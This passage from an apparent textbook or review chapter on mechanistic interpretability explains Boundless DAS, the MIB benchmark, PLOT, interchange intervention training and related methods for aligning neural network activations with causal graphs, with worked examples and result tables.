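With DAS, the researcher still has to choose the number of dimensions. For a layer with 1,024 activations, trying every option would mean fitting a separate rotation for each number from 1 to 1,024. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number together with the rotation.

The rotated coordinates stand in a fixed order, and each variable gets the stretch between two movable boundaries. A hard boundary can't move gradually, so the method begins with blurred ones. For variable $j$, the share of coordinate $k$ that comes from the source is

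$$(M_j)_k = \sigma\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right) \cdot \sigma\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are the boundaries, and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how gradual the step is. At first each coordinate is a mixture of its base and source values. As training lowers $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1, the shares approach 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them. For the final test, the researchers round the shares to 1 or 0, so the swap is an ordinary one again.

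Wu and colleagues used this to study Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. Each prompt asked the model to say yes if a price was within a given range, such as 2.50 to 7.50 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers hadn't trained it on this task, so unlike BERT in the 2021 study, it had no training on the intermediate variables.

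They wrote down four graphs that each solve the task perfectly. For each graph, the table gives the highest IIA at any of the layers and token positions they tried, and the approximate IIA for a random rotation. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Intermediate variables in the graph | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound; whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
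| The midpoint of the range | 70% | 60% |
| The two bounds together, as one variable | 72% | 60% |

In a typical swap for the first graph, the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both prices are outside their ranges, so the answer to each is no. The source's price is above its lower bound, so the swap should make Alpaca treat 1.50 as if it were above 2.50. Since 1.50 is also below 7.50, the answer for the base should change to yes.

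The results favour the two graphs with boundary checks, which score about 40 and 36 points above a random rotation, compared with 10 to 12 for the other two. The first graph's lead over the second is only weak evidence against the second, because both can describe the same network. A network that checks both boundaries also checks the lower one, and Wu and colleagues found that aligning two variables at once is harder and lowers the scores slightly. They also point out that they tested only the graphs they thought of. The experiment can't rule out a fifth graph that would do as well.

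They also checked whether the alignment still worked on prompts unlike those used to fit it. They fitted the alignment for the lower-bound graph on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it, without refitting, on 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. For the graph with both boundaries, adding an irrelevant sentence such as "Kiwis fly in their dreams." before the instruction lowered IIA from 86% to 83%. Asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" also gave 83%, although the alignment then failed in the top layers at the last token, where Alpaca computes the particular word it will output.

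A control experiment shows how much these transfer tests matter. The researchers ran Boundless DAS on a model of the same design with random weights, which can't do the task. At some positions it still reached an IIA of 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer. That score fell to zero on all the changed prompts. Geiger and colleagues had similarly found that, in random networks on the shapes task, DAS could raise IIA above chance only when the hidden layer was far wider than the input. Wider layers contain more accidental structure for the search to find, so this kind of check matters more for larger models.

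The two-boundary alignment scored 71% on prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. Each successfully aligned variable took up 5 to 10% of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

Fitting one alignment to 20,000 training pairs took about an hour and a half on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. All the experiments together took about two weeks on two machines with eight A100s each.

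### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Researchers usually test a new method on tasks they chose themselves, so it's hard to tell which method is better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and one of its tracks compares ways of locating causal variables. Participants all get the same language models, causal graphs and base-source pairs, and the organisers score their submitted alignments on a private test set. The organisers exclude inputs that the model answers wrongly.

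In the multiple-choice tasks, the graph has one variable for the position of the correct answer and another for the letter at that position. To tell the two apart, some sources change both the position of the correct answer and the letters. Swapping the position variable should then give the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the letter variable should give the source's letter. Another task uses prompts about cities, with separate variables for a city's country, continent and language.

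Mueller and colleagues compared five methods, each working on the activations at one layer and token position. The simplest swaps all of these activations. Three others use the graph to learn a mask that selects what to swap from a fixed list. The list contains single units in one method, principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The fifth method is DAS. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

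| Variable and model | DAS | Mask on units | Mask on components | Mask on autoencoder features | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the answer, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
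| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |

DAS had the best average for every variable and model except the carried digit in Gemma-2's addition, where every method was at chance. Its lead over the mask on units supports the lesson of version B that directions are generally better places to look than single units. The autoencoder features did no better than plain units, which is disappointing for a popular tool. However, they were at a disadvantage because nobody trained them to match these graphs, whereas DAS builds its directions for the specific variable. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS's scores as a target for methods that have to work without the graph.

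The row for the answer's letter shows that a high best-layer score can be easy to get. In the graph, swapping the letter always produces the source's output. Swapping all the activations at the last token of a late layer does the same, so it scores 100% without isolating anything. Swapping the position is a harder test, because the expected output may be a letter that is neither input's answer.

### Narrowing the search before fitting

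DAS fits a separate rotation at every site, so searching all the layers of a language model is slow. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first picks out promising sites using a comparison that needs less compute.

For every variable in the graph, the method swaps the variable's value on many base-source pairs and lists the resulting changes in the output. It does the same for every candidate site in the network. These lists, called effect signatures, can be compared directly even though the graph and the network have nothing else in common. In version A, for example, swapping $V$ changes the graph's output on 12 of the 64 pairs, and swapping $h_1$ makes the same changes to the network's output on the same pairs.

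They then match the two sets of signatures with optimal transport, a technique for moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Each variable starts with an equal amount of material to be moved to the sites, and the cost of moving each unit is the squared distance between the variable's signature and the site's. The result is a table of weights linking variables to sites. When most sites are probably irrelevant, a variant allows those sites to receive no material.

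For each variable, the researchers keep the few sites with the largest weights. They use a second set of pairs to choose how many sites to swap together and how strongly, and a third set to compute the final score. They can also choose a layer this way first, then either match parts of that layer or run DAS there.

On the task with two pairs of shapes, PLOT selected a handful of the network's 48 hidden units for each variable and reached an average IIA of 99.3% in about 4 seconds on a laptop. DAS reached 99.7% in 184 seconds. The brute-force search of 2023 had reached at most 73%, but it tried only neighbouring units, while PLOT can combine any units in any layers. The two studies trained different networks, so their results don't contradict each other, but some of the advantage of DAS in 2023 may have come from comparing it with a weak search method.

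Single units worked much less well on binary addition. A small recurrent network read two four-bit numbers one pair of bits at a time, and the variables were the three internal carries. A two-stage PLOT search scored 79% on blocks of units and 94% on principal components. Components can help, as in Version B, where the two principal components are exactly $h_1$ and $h_2$ because "$a$ and $b$" and $c$ are independent and vary by different amounts. Variables in a real network are often correlated, so components may not line up with them. Using PLOT to choose the time step and DAS to find the directions scored 99%, the same as running DAS at every time step, and took 15 seconds instead of 55.

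The largest experiment used Gemma-2 on MIB's multiple-choice task, with 26 layers to search. Chang and colleagues fitted each method on 200 pairs and tested it on pairs where the variable changes, so an intervention that changed nothing would score zero.

| Method | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT in two stages, units | 76% | 90% | 49 |
| PLOT in two stages, components | 76% | 96% | 68 |
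| Mask on components | 77% | 94% | 15 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88% | 87% | 25 |
| DAS on every layer | 92% | 87% | 510 |

PLOT is most useful here as a guide for DAS. Using it this way cuts the time by a factor of 20 but lowers the score on the position by four points. On its own, PLOT does no better than the mask on components, which is several times faster. The components' higher scores on the letter are weaker evidence than they seem, because a swap that carries over the source's whole answer counts as a success for that variable.

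### How Llama adds months and weekdays

DAS can also help show how a model performs a task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space. An obvious hypothesis is that the model moves six steps around this circle.

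The researchers tested months, weekdays, hours of the day and ordinary sums of two numbers up to 100. For offsets of at most one cycle, the model got 82% of the months right, 92% of the weekdays and 97% of the hours. The graph had variables for the starting concept (August), the offset (six) and the resulting concept (February). The researchers fitted DAS at the last token of the prompt, separately for each task and after each half of every layer, with up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and sums. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so trying every size from 1 to 8 dimensions after each half-layer takes 512 fits for each variable.

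The model seems to combine its inputs in the second half of layer 18. Just before it, IIA was above 95% for both the starting concept and the offset. Just after it, IIA for the starting month had fallen by about 80 points, and within the next layers IIA for the resulting concept reached 100%. The pattern was nearly the same for all the tasks, including ordinary sums, which have no cycle.

That similarity suggested that Llama adds the numbers, treating August as the eighth month and computing 6 + 8 = 14. The researchers tested this by swapping activations between tasks, within the dimensions that DAS had found for the results. If Llama adds, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce February, two months into the second year. At layer 18, such swaps produced the predicted concept at least 40% of the time for each of the three cycles. For months, they did so about as often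 as the model normally answers correctly.

In the other direction, copying activations from "six months after August" into a sum should give 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114, and Llama never answered with a month. Adding three or fifteen months to the same starting month leads to the same month, but the copied activations gave different numbers, so the model hadn't yet converted the sum into a month. Even when Llama answered a question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activations contained the right sum in 63% of cases, so it often adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month.

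These swaps are better evidence than the DAS scores alone, because DAS fitted each task separately and its loss did not reward agreement between months and sums. The circle of months appears at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

To find out how the model represents the total, the researchers then trained probes on ordinary sums. They found that the activations encode where a number falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A cycle of 10, for example, gives the last digit. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, but the researchers had to exaggerate the signal tenfold, so other directions may also be involved. They traced the addition to 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer.

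### Choices that affect the result

The choice of layer greatly affects the score because a variable may exist for only part of the computation. On the shapes task, the same graph scored 100% in the first hidden layer and 57% in the second. In Llama, the starting month was present before one step and largely gone after it. A low score in one layer is therefore weak evidence against a graph, and researchers usually try many layers. Each extra layer adds another chance of a high score by luck, so it's safer to choose the layer on one set of pairs and report the score on another, as Chang and colleagues do.

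Token positions raise the same problem. In Alpaca, the boundary checks appeared a token or two after the price, had less effect at the next few tokens, and appeared again at the last token before the answer. Rotating the activations of all the tokens together would avoid having to choose positions, but the size of the rotation matrix grows with the square of the number of activations. For ten of Alpaca's tokens, the matrix would have more than 1.6 billion entries, too many for Wu and colleagues' hardware. Researchers therefore search a few positions that seem likely. The right position can also shift between prompts, for instance when a longer question moves the correct answer further along, so MIB allows alignments that follow a chosen token.

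Swapping too few dimensions leaves part of the variable behind, while swapping too many also brings over other information from the source. For example, swapping both dimensions of version B scores only 40 out of 64. A number of dimensions that works well may still reflect the search method rather than the network. In one run on Gemma-2, DAS on every layer selected 32 dimensions for the position of the answer, while DAS guided by PLOT selected 256 in the same layer. For the letter, the two searches also gave different layers.

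Finally, the researcher chooses the class of alignment map. Single units are the easiest to inspect, but they fail on version B. Principal components and autoencoder features are the same for every hypothesis, so the graph only affects which ones the researcher selects. A rotation can point in any direction, so it is more likely to find a variable but also more likely to fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Geiger and colleagues note that a rotation may still miss a variable that the network stores along a curve, and that an invertible non-linear map might then be more suitable. Non-linear maps give the search much more freedom, so a high score from one needs more scrutiny.

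## Training a network so that its parts match a chosen causal graph

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduces interchange intervention training (IIT), which trains a network to match a causal graph under a fixed alignment, whereas DAS adjusts the alignment and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher first decides which part of the network will hold each variable. Training then pushes the network to give the right answer on ordinary inputs and the graph's answer after each swap.

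### One training step

For a variable $V$ assigned to a part $L$ of the network, the combined loss is

$$\sum_{b} \mathrm{CE}\left(N_\theta(b),\, y_b\right) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\left(N_\theta^{L \leftarrow s}(b),\; G^{V \leftarrow s}(b)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y_b$ is the right answer for input $b$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum is the ordinary task loss. The second, the counterfactual loss, has the same form as the loss in DAS, but training now changes $\theta$ instead of the rotation.

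Consider a third version of the small network, in which some of $c$ leaks into the first unit:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1) + 0.6c, \qquad u_2 = 0.6c$$

The output is 1 when $u_1 + u_2$ exceeds 0.5, which is correct for all eight inputs. The researcher wants $u_1$ to hold $V$ = "$a$ and $b$", but replacing the base's $u_1$ with the source's gives the graph's answer on only 52 of the 64 base-source pairs. It fails when the source has $V$ false and $c = 1$ and the base has $c = 0$, because the swap carries the leaked 0.6 into the base.

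To apply cross-entropy, let the network's probability of answering 1 be $\sigma(10(u_1 + u_2 - 0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the smooth step used in Boundless DAS. Suppose training can change only the two weights of 0.6.

1. Take the base $a = b = c = 0$ and the source $a = b = 0$, $c = 1$. $V$ is false on the source and $c$ is 0 on the base, so the graph's answer is 0.
2. Run the network on the source, which gives $u_1 = 0.6$, and put this value into the base's run, where $u_2 = 0$. The network gives the wrong answer, 1, a probability of 0.73. The counterfactual loss is $-\ln 0.27$, about 1.31.
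3. Find how the loss changes with each weight. For the weight in $u_1$ the slope is $10 \times 0.73 = 7.3$. For the weight in $u_2$ it is zero, because $c$ is 0 on the base. The task loss on this base doesn't depend on either weight.
4. With a step size of 0.02 and $\lambda = 1$, the weight in $u_1$ falls by about 0.15, from 0.6 to 0.45.

The swap now transfers a value of 0.45, which is below the threshold. All 64 swaps succeed, and the ordinary outputs are still correct. The correction reached the weight through the source's run. In a larger network, weights below the swapped part usually get one correction through the source's run and another through the base's.

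### What zero loss guarantees

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the counterfactual loss is zero over all base-source pairs, the graph is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero. A zero term means the network gives the graph's answer on that pair, and for a graph with one intermediate variable, abstraction requires exactly this on every pair.

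The converse doesn't hold. After the step above, the graph is an abstraction of the small network, but the loss on the training pair is still 0.49. In practice, cross-entropy gets close to zero without reaching it, but a weaker condition is enough. If the sum of the losses over all pairs is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, then each term is too, so the network gives more than half its probability to the graph's answer on every pair.

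If the loss is higher than that, the match may be only partial, and the researcher has to measure IIA to find out how many swaps fail. Even when IIA is perfect, impurities can remain, such as the $0.45c$ in $u_1$, which is just too small to change any output.

The guarantee also covers only the pairs in the sum, and large tasks have too many pairs to include them all. For graphs with several variables, Geiger and colleagues train one variable at a time and build the others' calculations into the graph's rules. Zero loss on each variable alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the full graph predicts what happens when a researcher swaps the values of two variables at once.

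### Three tests of the method

MNIST-PVR is a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the right answer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right. The training images leave out certain digits at certain positions, for example 1, 2 and 3 at the top right, so a network has to apply what it learned about a digit in one position to another.

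The graph has a variable for each of the four digits. Geiger and colleagues assigned each variable to the matching quadrant of an early layer of ResNet18, a standard image network. Because all four variables have the same type, they also swapped activations between quadrants, for instance from bottom right to top right.

They compared IIT with two other ways of using the same graph. Multi-task training adds small classifiers that read each digit from its quadrant and uses their errors to update the network. Data augmentation pastes a quadrant of one image into another and uses the graph to label the result.

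| Training method | Accuracy on test images | IIA on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 21% |
| Multi-task | 0% | 21% |
| Data augmentation | 91% | 92% |
| IIT without swaps between quadrants | 0% | 17% |
| IIT | 94% | 95% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96% | 97% |

IIT solves a task on which standard training fails completely, but most of the gain seems to come from the swaps between quadrants, which teach the network that a 2 means the same thing in every quadrant. The training images never show this. Pasting pieces of images also teaches it and gets within three points of IIT. The standard network had an IIA of 89% on the training images but 21% on the test images, so IIA on familiar inputs can be a poor guide to IIA on new ones.

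In ReaSCAN, a network reads a command and a map and must output the moves that take an agent to the right object. The graph has variables for the object's size, colour and shape, and for its horizontal and vertical distance from the agent. The four tests use combinations missing from training: yellow squares, small cylinders, targets to the south-west, and routes of more than ten actions. The table gives the percentage of commands for which the network output exactly the right actions, averaged over three runs, with IIA in brackets.

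| Training method | Yellow squares | Small cylinders | South-west | Long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56 (44) | 42 (36) | 0 (0) | 6 (0) |
| Multi-task | 77 (68) | 39 (46) | 0 (0) | 9 (0) |
| IIT | 74 (71) | 66 (65) | 0 (5) | 10 (5) |
| IIT and multi-task | 80 (71) | 75 (75) | 15 (12) | 26 (8) |

IIT clearly helps with sizes but does no better than multi-task training on colours. The graph solves all these commands, so the low scores for direction and length mean that the network didn't learn all of the graph's rules.

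The best evidence that IIT changes a network's internals comes from natural language inference, the task from the 2021 study of BERT. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on whole sentences only, using a graph whose one intermediate variable is the relation between the two verb phrases. When they placed this variable at layer 6 or later, accuracy and IIA were both close to 100%. Training with data augmentation instead of IIT also gave near-perfect accuracy, but IIA was very low, which shows that this network does not use the variable where the researchers put it.

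Results depend heavily on where in the network the variable is placed. Early layers of BERT gave worse results, while late layers didn't work for MNIST-PVR. With IIT, a researcher doesn't have to search a trained network for the variable, but may have to train several networks to find a place where it can go.

### Controlling the parts outside the graph

IIT overwrites only the parts that the researcher has assigned to a variable, so other parts can still influence the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three units, only one of which corresponds to a node of the graph. Suppose that unit holds $3x + 2$, the other two hold $x$ and $-x$, and the output is the sum of all three. For $x = 1$ the output is 5, and swapping in the first unit's value from $x = 4$ gives 14, as it should. But swapping in the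 second unit's value from $x = 4$ changes the output from 5 to 8, even though that unit corresponds to no node of the graph.

Strict IIT adds a third term to the loss to prevent this:

$$\mu \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\left(N_\theta^{U \leftarrow s}(b),\; y_b\right)$$

$U$ is a part of the network that has no counterpart in the graph, and $\mu$ is the weight of the term. After a swap in $U$, the network should still give the right answer for the base. Each training round swaps one randomly chosen assigned part and, separately, one randomly chosen unassigned part, and also runs the network normally.

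Gupta and colleagues used strict IIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known algorithms. The graphs for 85 of them come from short programs that Tracr, a compiler, can turn directly into transformers. Tracr's own transformers also have known algorithms, but most of their weights are zero, so they are a poor stand-in for trained networks. Strict IIT produces weights much more like those from ordinary training. The last graph simplifies a published account of how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

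The researchers trained the 16 main networks until every swap on held-out inputs gave the right result, whether the swapped part was in the graph or outside it. In later tests, no single part outside the graph changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most never did. Plain IIT left several such parts with much larger effects. With strict IIT, the researchers know which parts compute the output, so they can use these networks to check explanation methods.

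The answers may still not be completely right. The strict loss overwrites one unassigned part at a time, so it could miss backup copies, as single swaps did with the majority vote among three units. Gupta and colleagues also replaced activations with their averages, which gave results similar to the swaps, and with zeros, which gave different results. In one network, zeroing the typical part outside the graph changed 75% of the outputs. They accept that their graphs may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The networks are very small, and each performs only one task.

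### An explainer that mirrors a classifier

Whereas IIT changes the original network, *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) leaves it unchanged and trains a second network to match it. It explains classifiers that take an image with text as input, such as a meme that may be offensive. In these classifiers, an encoder turns the input into a vector, and a small final network, the head, turns the vector into an answer.

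The explainer passes the same vector to GPT-2, which writes an explanation in words. Another network turns GPT-2's output scores back into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's head turns that into an answer. Four losses train the explainer:

- GPT-2 learns to write explanations like those in a set of examples.
- The explainer's answers should match the classifier's.
- The two heads should have the same weights.
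- When the researchers swap the same random 20% of units in both heads, the outputs should still match.

The researchers tested the explainer by changing the classifier's vector until the classifier's answer changed, then checking whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. Their score combines this agreement with how often the explainer gave a usable answer. CAuSE scored higher than versions without the last two losses in ten of twelve combinations of classifier and data set.

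When asked whether a storm was going on in one photograph, the classifier answered "yes", and CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have relied on this shortcut. Their tests don't establish that, because they compare the two networks' answers without checking whether the photograph's colour affected the classifier.

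Their proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier has a similar gap. It assumes that GPT-2 and the network after it return the vector unchanged, which the researchers derive only for an idealised case with two neurons. Even if this held for the full system, GPT-2's output scores could carry the information without the words describing it. For one antisemitic meme, the explainer, like the classifier, labelled the meme offensive, but it gave negative stereotypes about Muslims as the reason.

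### Shaping the effect of each concept

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train for a simpler property than agreement with a full graph. They want the concepts present in an input to produce the output, and absent concepts to have no effect. Their system, CCW-Net, keeps most of a trained network frozen and replaces its last stage. The new stage has one vector for each concept, and the output depends only on these vectors. A vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, so an absent concept should have a vector close to zero.

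Besides the losses for the task and for recognising the concepts, training uses four alignment losses:

- **Necessity:** filling an absent concept's slot with a vector for its presence shouldn't change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the present concepts should add up to the right output.
- **Independence:** the contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.
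- **Presence:** each present concept should contribute at least an equal share.

The necessity loss is odd if the concepts are supposed to be causes. In IIT, setting a concept to "present" should change the output whenever the graph predicts a change, but this loss penalises any change. It also seems to conflict with independence, because if contributions add up, filling an empty slot with a realistic vector should add that concept's contribution.

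To evaluate the system, the researchers mixed concept vectors from similar inputs and measured how much each slot changed the output when the slot's label stayed the same. The table gives the share of this effect that came from concepts that were present. In the aircraft task, one plane follows another, and the concepts include "climb" and "dive". The earlier systems are CW-Net for the aircraft and the car, and a concept bottleneck model for the birds. For the birds, the researchers used a simpler measure and didn't train with the alignment losses.

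| System | Aircraft | Racing car | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW-Net | 94.5% | 89.8% | – |
| CCW-Net without alignment losses | 88.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Earlier system | 50.0% | 33.1% | 41.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the design, in which an absent concept contributes almost nothing. The alignment losses add six points for the aircraft and two for the car, though the two-point gain is well within the uncertainty across ten training runs. The earlier systems recognised the concepts nearly as well as CCW-Net did, so accurate concept labels are not evidence that the output depends on the right concepts.

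### Costs and limits

These methods needn't reduce accuracy. IIT improved accuracy on the hardest tests, though Geiger and colleagues chose tests where the graph supplies knowledge missing from the training data. CCW-Net's error on the car task was 28 times the earlier system's (0.0419 against 0.0015), although the car still got round the track. The error was the same without the alignment losses, so the increase came from CCW-Net's design.

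A bigger problem is that someone has to supply the graph. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts IIT with its own approach, in which networks have to discover their own organisation from the effects of interventions. Researchers can't use IIT to tell whether they picked the wrong graph, because it can make a network follow any graph that solves the task and fits the network's design. For example, a network with the hidden units $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - c)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - b - c)$ that outputs 1 when both are zero passes every swap for the rival graph with the variables "$a$ or $c$" and "$b$ or $c$". Success with IIT therefore doesn't show which graph describes a network that learned the task in the ordinary way.

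CCW-Net has the same weakness with its list of concepts. In the car task, the full list gave a share of 75% in a separate set of experiments, while lists that merged two concepts gave anything from 57% to 96%, so a worse list can get a better score. When Rountree and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the data in the aircraft task, the share fell from 97% to 72%, while the accuracy of the concepts hardly changed.

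A network trained to match a graph can also differ a lot from an ordinary one that does the same task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training of GPT-2 that concentrates a behaviour in fewer parts, and uses swaps to test the published account of how GPT-2 picks the right person in a sentence. For the parts that produce the final name, IIA was 99.5% both before and after training. For the intermediate step, which suppresses the wrong name, it was 64.5% in the unmodified model and 93% in the retrained one. Someone who studied only the retrained model would therefore overestimate how well the account of this step fits the original.

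## Building a Bayesian causal model from a network's activations

Harradon and colleagues start from a trained image classifier, whereas interchange interventions, DAS and IIT all require someone to propose a causal graph first. They compress the classifier's activations into a few concept variables, switch those variables off at random, and fit a Bayesian causal model to the results. They developed the method at Charles River Analytics, a US company, for an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

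### What the concepts should preserve

The method needs a function that turns the network's neurons $R$ into a set of concepts $C$. With $I$ for the inputs and $O$ for the outputs, the researchers want this function to meet two conditions:

$$\sum_R P(O, I, R) = \sum_C P(O, I, C)$$

$$P(O, I \mid R, do(i')) = P(O, I \mid C, do(i'))$$

Under the first condition, each combination of input and output has the same probability in the concept model as in the network. Under the second, the model and the network respond the same way when someone sets part of the input to a new value $i'$.

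These conditions are weaker than causal abstraction, because neither covers interventions on the concepts themselves. Suppose a model of version A of the small network has three concepts, "$a$ and $b$", "$c$" and "($a$ and $b$) or $c$". Each depends directly on the input, and the output equals the third. This model meets both conditions, but it implies that setting "$a$ and $b$" to true never changes the output. In the network, setting it to true changes the output whenever "$a$ and $b$" is false and $c$ is 0.

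### Compressing activations into concept images

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Harradon and colleagues train several autoencoders for each classifier, spaced evenly through its convolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters at every position in a picture and keep the picture's layout, so each part of the code is a small image, called a concept image, that is bright where some feature appears.

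A network's activations are partly arbitrary. Someone could insert two layers whose weights undo each other, and the activations between them could be almost any mixture of the old ones without affecting the output. Version B of the small network contains such a mixture. The researchers therefore look for the representation that is easiest to interpret, rather than using the raw activations as concepts. They want few concepts, each covering a connected area of the picture, which together keep the information needed for classification.

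Training combines three losses. Let $a$ be a layer's activations, $c_\theta$ the function that encodes them, $d_\theta$ the function that decodes them, and $r$ the rest of the classifier:

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = |d_\theta(c_\theta(a)) - a|_1$$

$$L_{\text{deep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r(a) \,\|\, r(d_\theta(c_\theta(a)))\big)$$

$$L = \lambda_{\text{shallow}} L_{\text{shallow}} + \lambda_{\text{deep}} L_{\text{deep}} + \lambda_{\text{interp}} L_{\text{interp}}$$

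The shallow loss adds up the differences between the original and reconstructed activations. The deep loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the classifier's outputs before and after the reconstruction. KL is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the classifier gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction lowers this to 0.8, the deep loss is about 0.037. The interpretability loss is lower when the codes are mostly zero, smooth across the picture and independent of one another.

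The deep loss has a much larger weight than the shallow one, which lets the autoencoder alter the activations slightly if that makes the code easier to read. The researchers chose the weights by adjusting them by factors of ten until the results seemed reasonable, which took one or two rounds per data set. They trained the autoencoder nearest the input first, inserted it into the classifier, and then trained the next.

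Version A shows what can go wrong when the deep loss dominates. An autoencoder could compress $(h_1, h_2)$ into one number $k$, which is 1 if either unit is 1, and decode it as $(0, k)$. The output is right on every input, so the deep loss is zero, but the code no longer has a variable for "$a$ and $b$". The shallow loss averages 0.375 over the eight inputs. If the shallow loss has a small enough weight, the gain from a simpler code could outweigh it.

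*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) found a similar problem in GPT-2. It compared three sparse autoencoders, trained in different ways, that raised the model's prediction error by similar amounts. The one trained to reconstruct activations used 69 features at a time on average, and the one trained only to match the model's outputs used 28. However, the output-trained autoencoder led to quite different activations in later layers, and retraining it from another random seed gave quite different features. The third was trained to match both the outputs and the activations in all later layers. It used 37 features at a time, its features were stable, and the later activations stayed much closer to the original. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on reconstruction first and adds the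 output loss only for a short final phase.

Harradon and colleagues do use a reconstruction loss, so their autoencoders needn't be as unstable. But they don't compare concepts from repeated training runs, or report how much accuracy the classifier loses when the autoencoders are inserted. Their causal model describes this modified classifier, which may differ from the original one.

### From concept images to probability tables

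With the autoencoders trained, the researchers build the causal model as follows:

1. Run many training images through the classifier with all the autoencoders in place.
2. On each run, set each concept image to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others. This also changes the concept images in later layers.
3. Discard the concept images that hardly vary. Many are always zero because of the interpretability loss.
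4. Average each remaining concept image over all its positions (mean-pooling), and sort the averages into two bins, low and high.
5. Draw arrows from every concept in one layer to every concept in the next, and from the last layer to the output. The first layer depends on the image's class label and any other labels that come with it.
6. Fit a probability table to each variable.

The random zeroing helps to separate concepts that usually occur together. If a person's outline and feet always appear in the same photographs, you can't tell from ordinary images which of them the classifier relies on, but you can by zeroing one at a time. The classifier in the published results has 14 listed concepts, so about 23% of the runs would zero none of them. The experiments only switch concepts off, so any prediction about switching one on relies on images where the concept was already present.

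The researchers assume the arrows, which follow the order of the layers, rather than learning them from data. The graph also treats concepts in one layer as independent once the previous layer is known, which can be wrong. Consider version A with the right answer as the class label. Among inputs labelled 1, $h_1$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and $h_2$ is 1 with probability 0.8. If the two were independent given the label, both would be 0 in $0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$ of these cases, and the model would predict an output of 0. In the network, they are never both 0 for these inputs, so the model breaks the first of the two conditions even though every table is correct.

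Pooling discards more information. A concept image with four positions has an average of 0.25 if any one position is 1 and the rest are 0, or if all four are 0.25. A head above a pair of shoulders and a head beside someone's feet therefore get the same value, though a later layer may treat them very differently. Sorting the averages into two bins then removes most of the remaining information. Setting a concept to "low" is also ambiguous in the fitted model, because the low bin includes both faint features and features that the researchers set to exactly zero.

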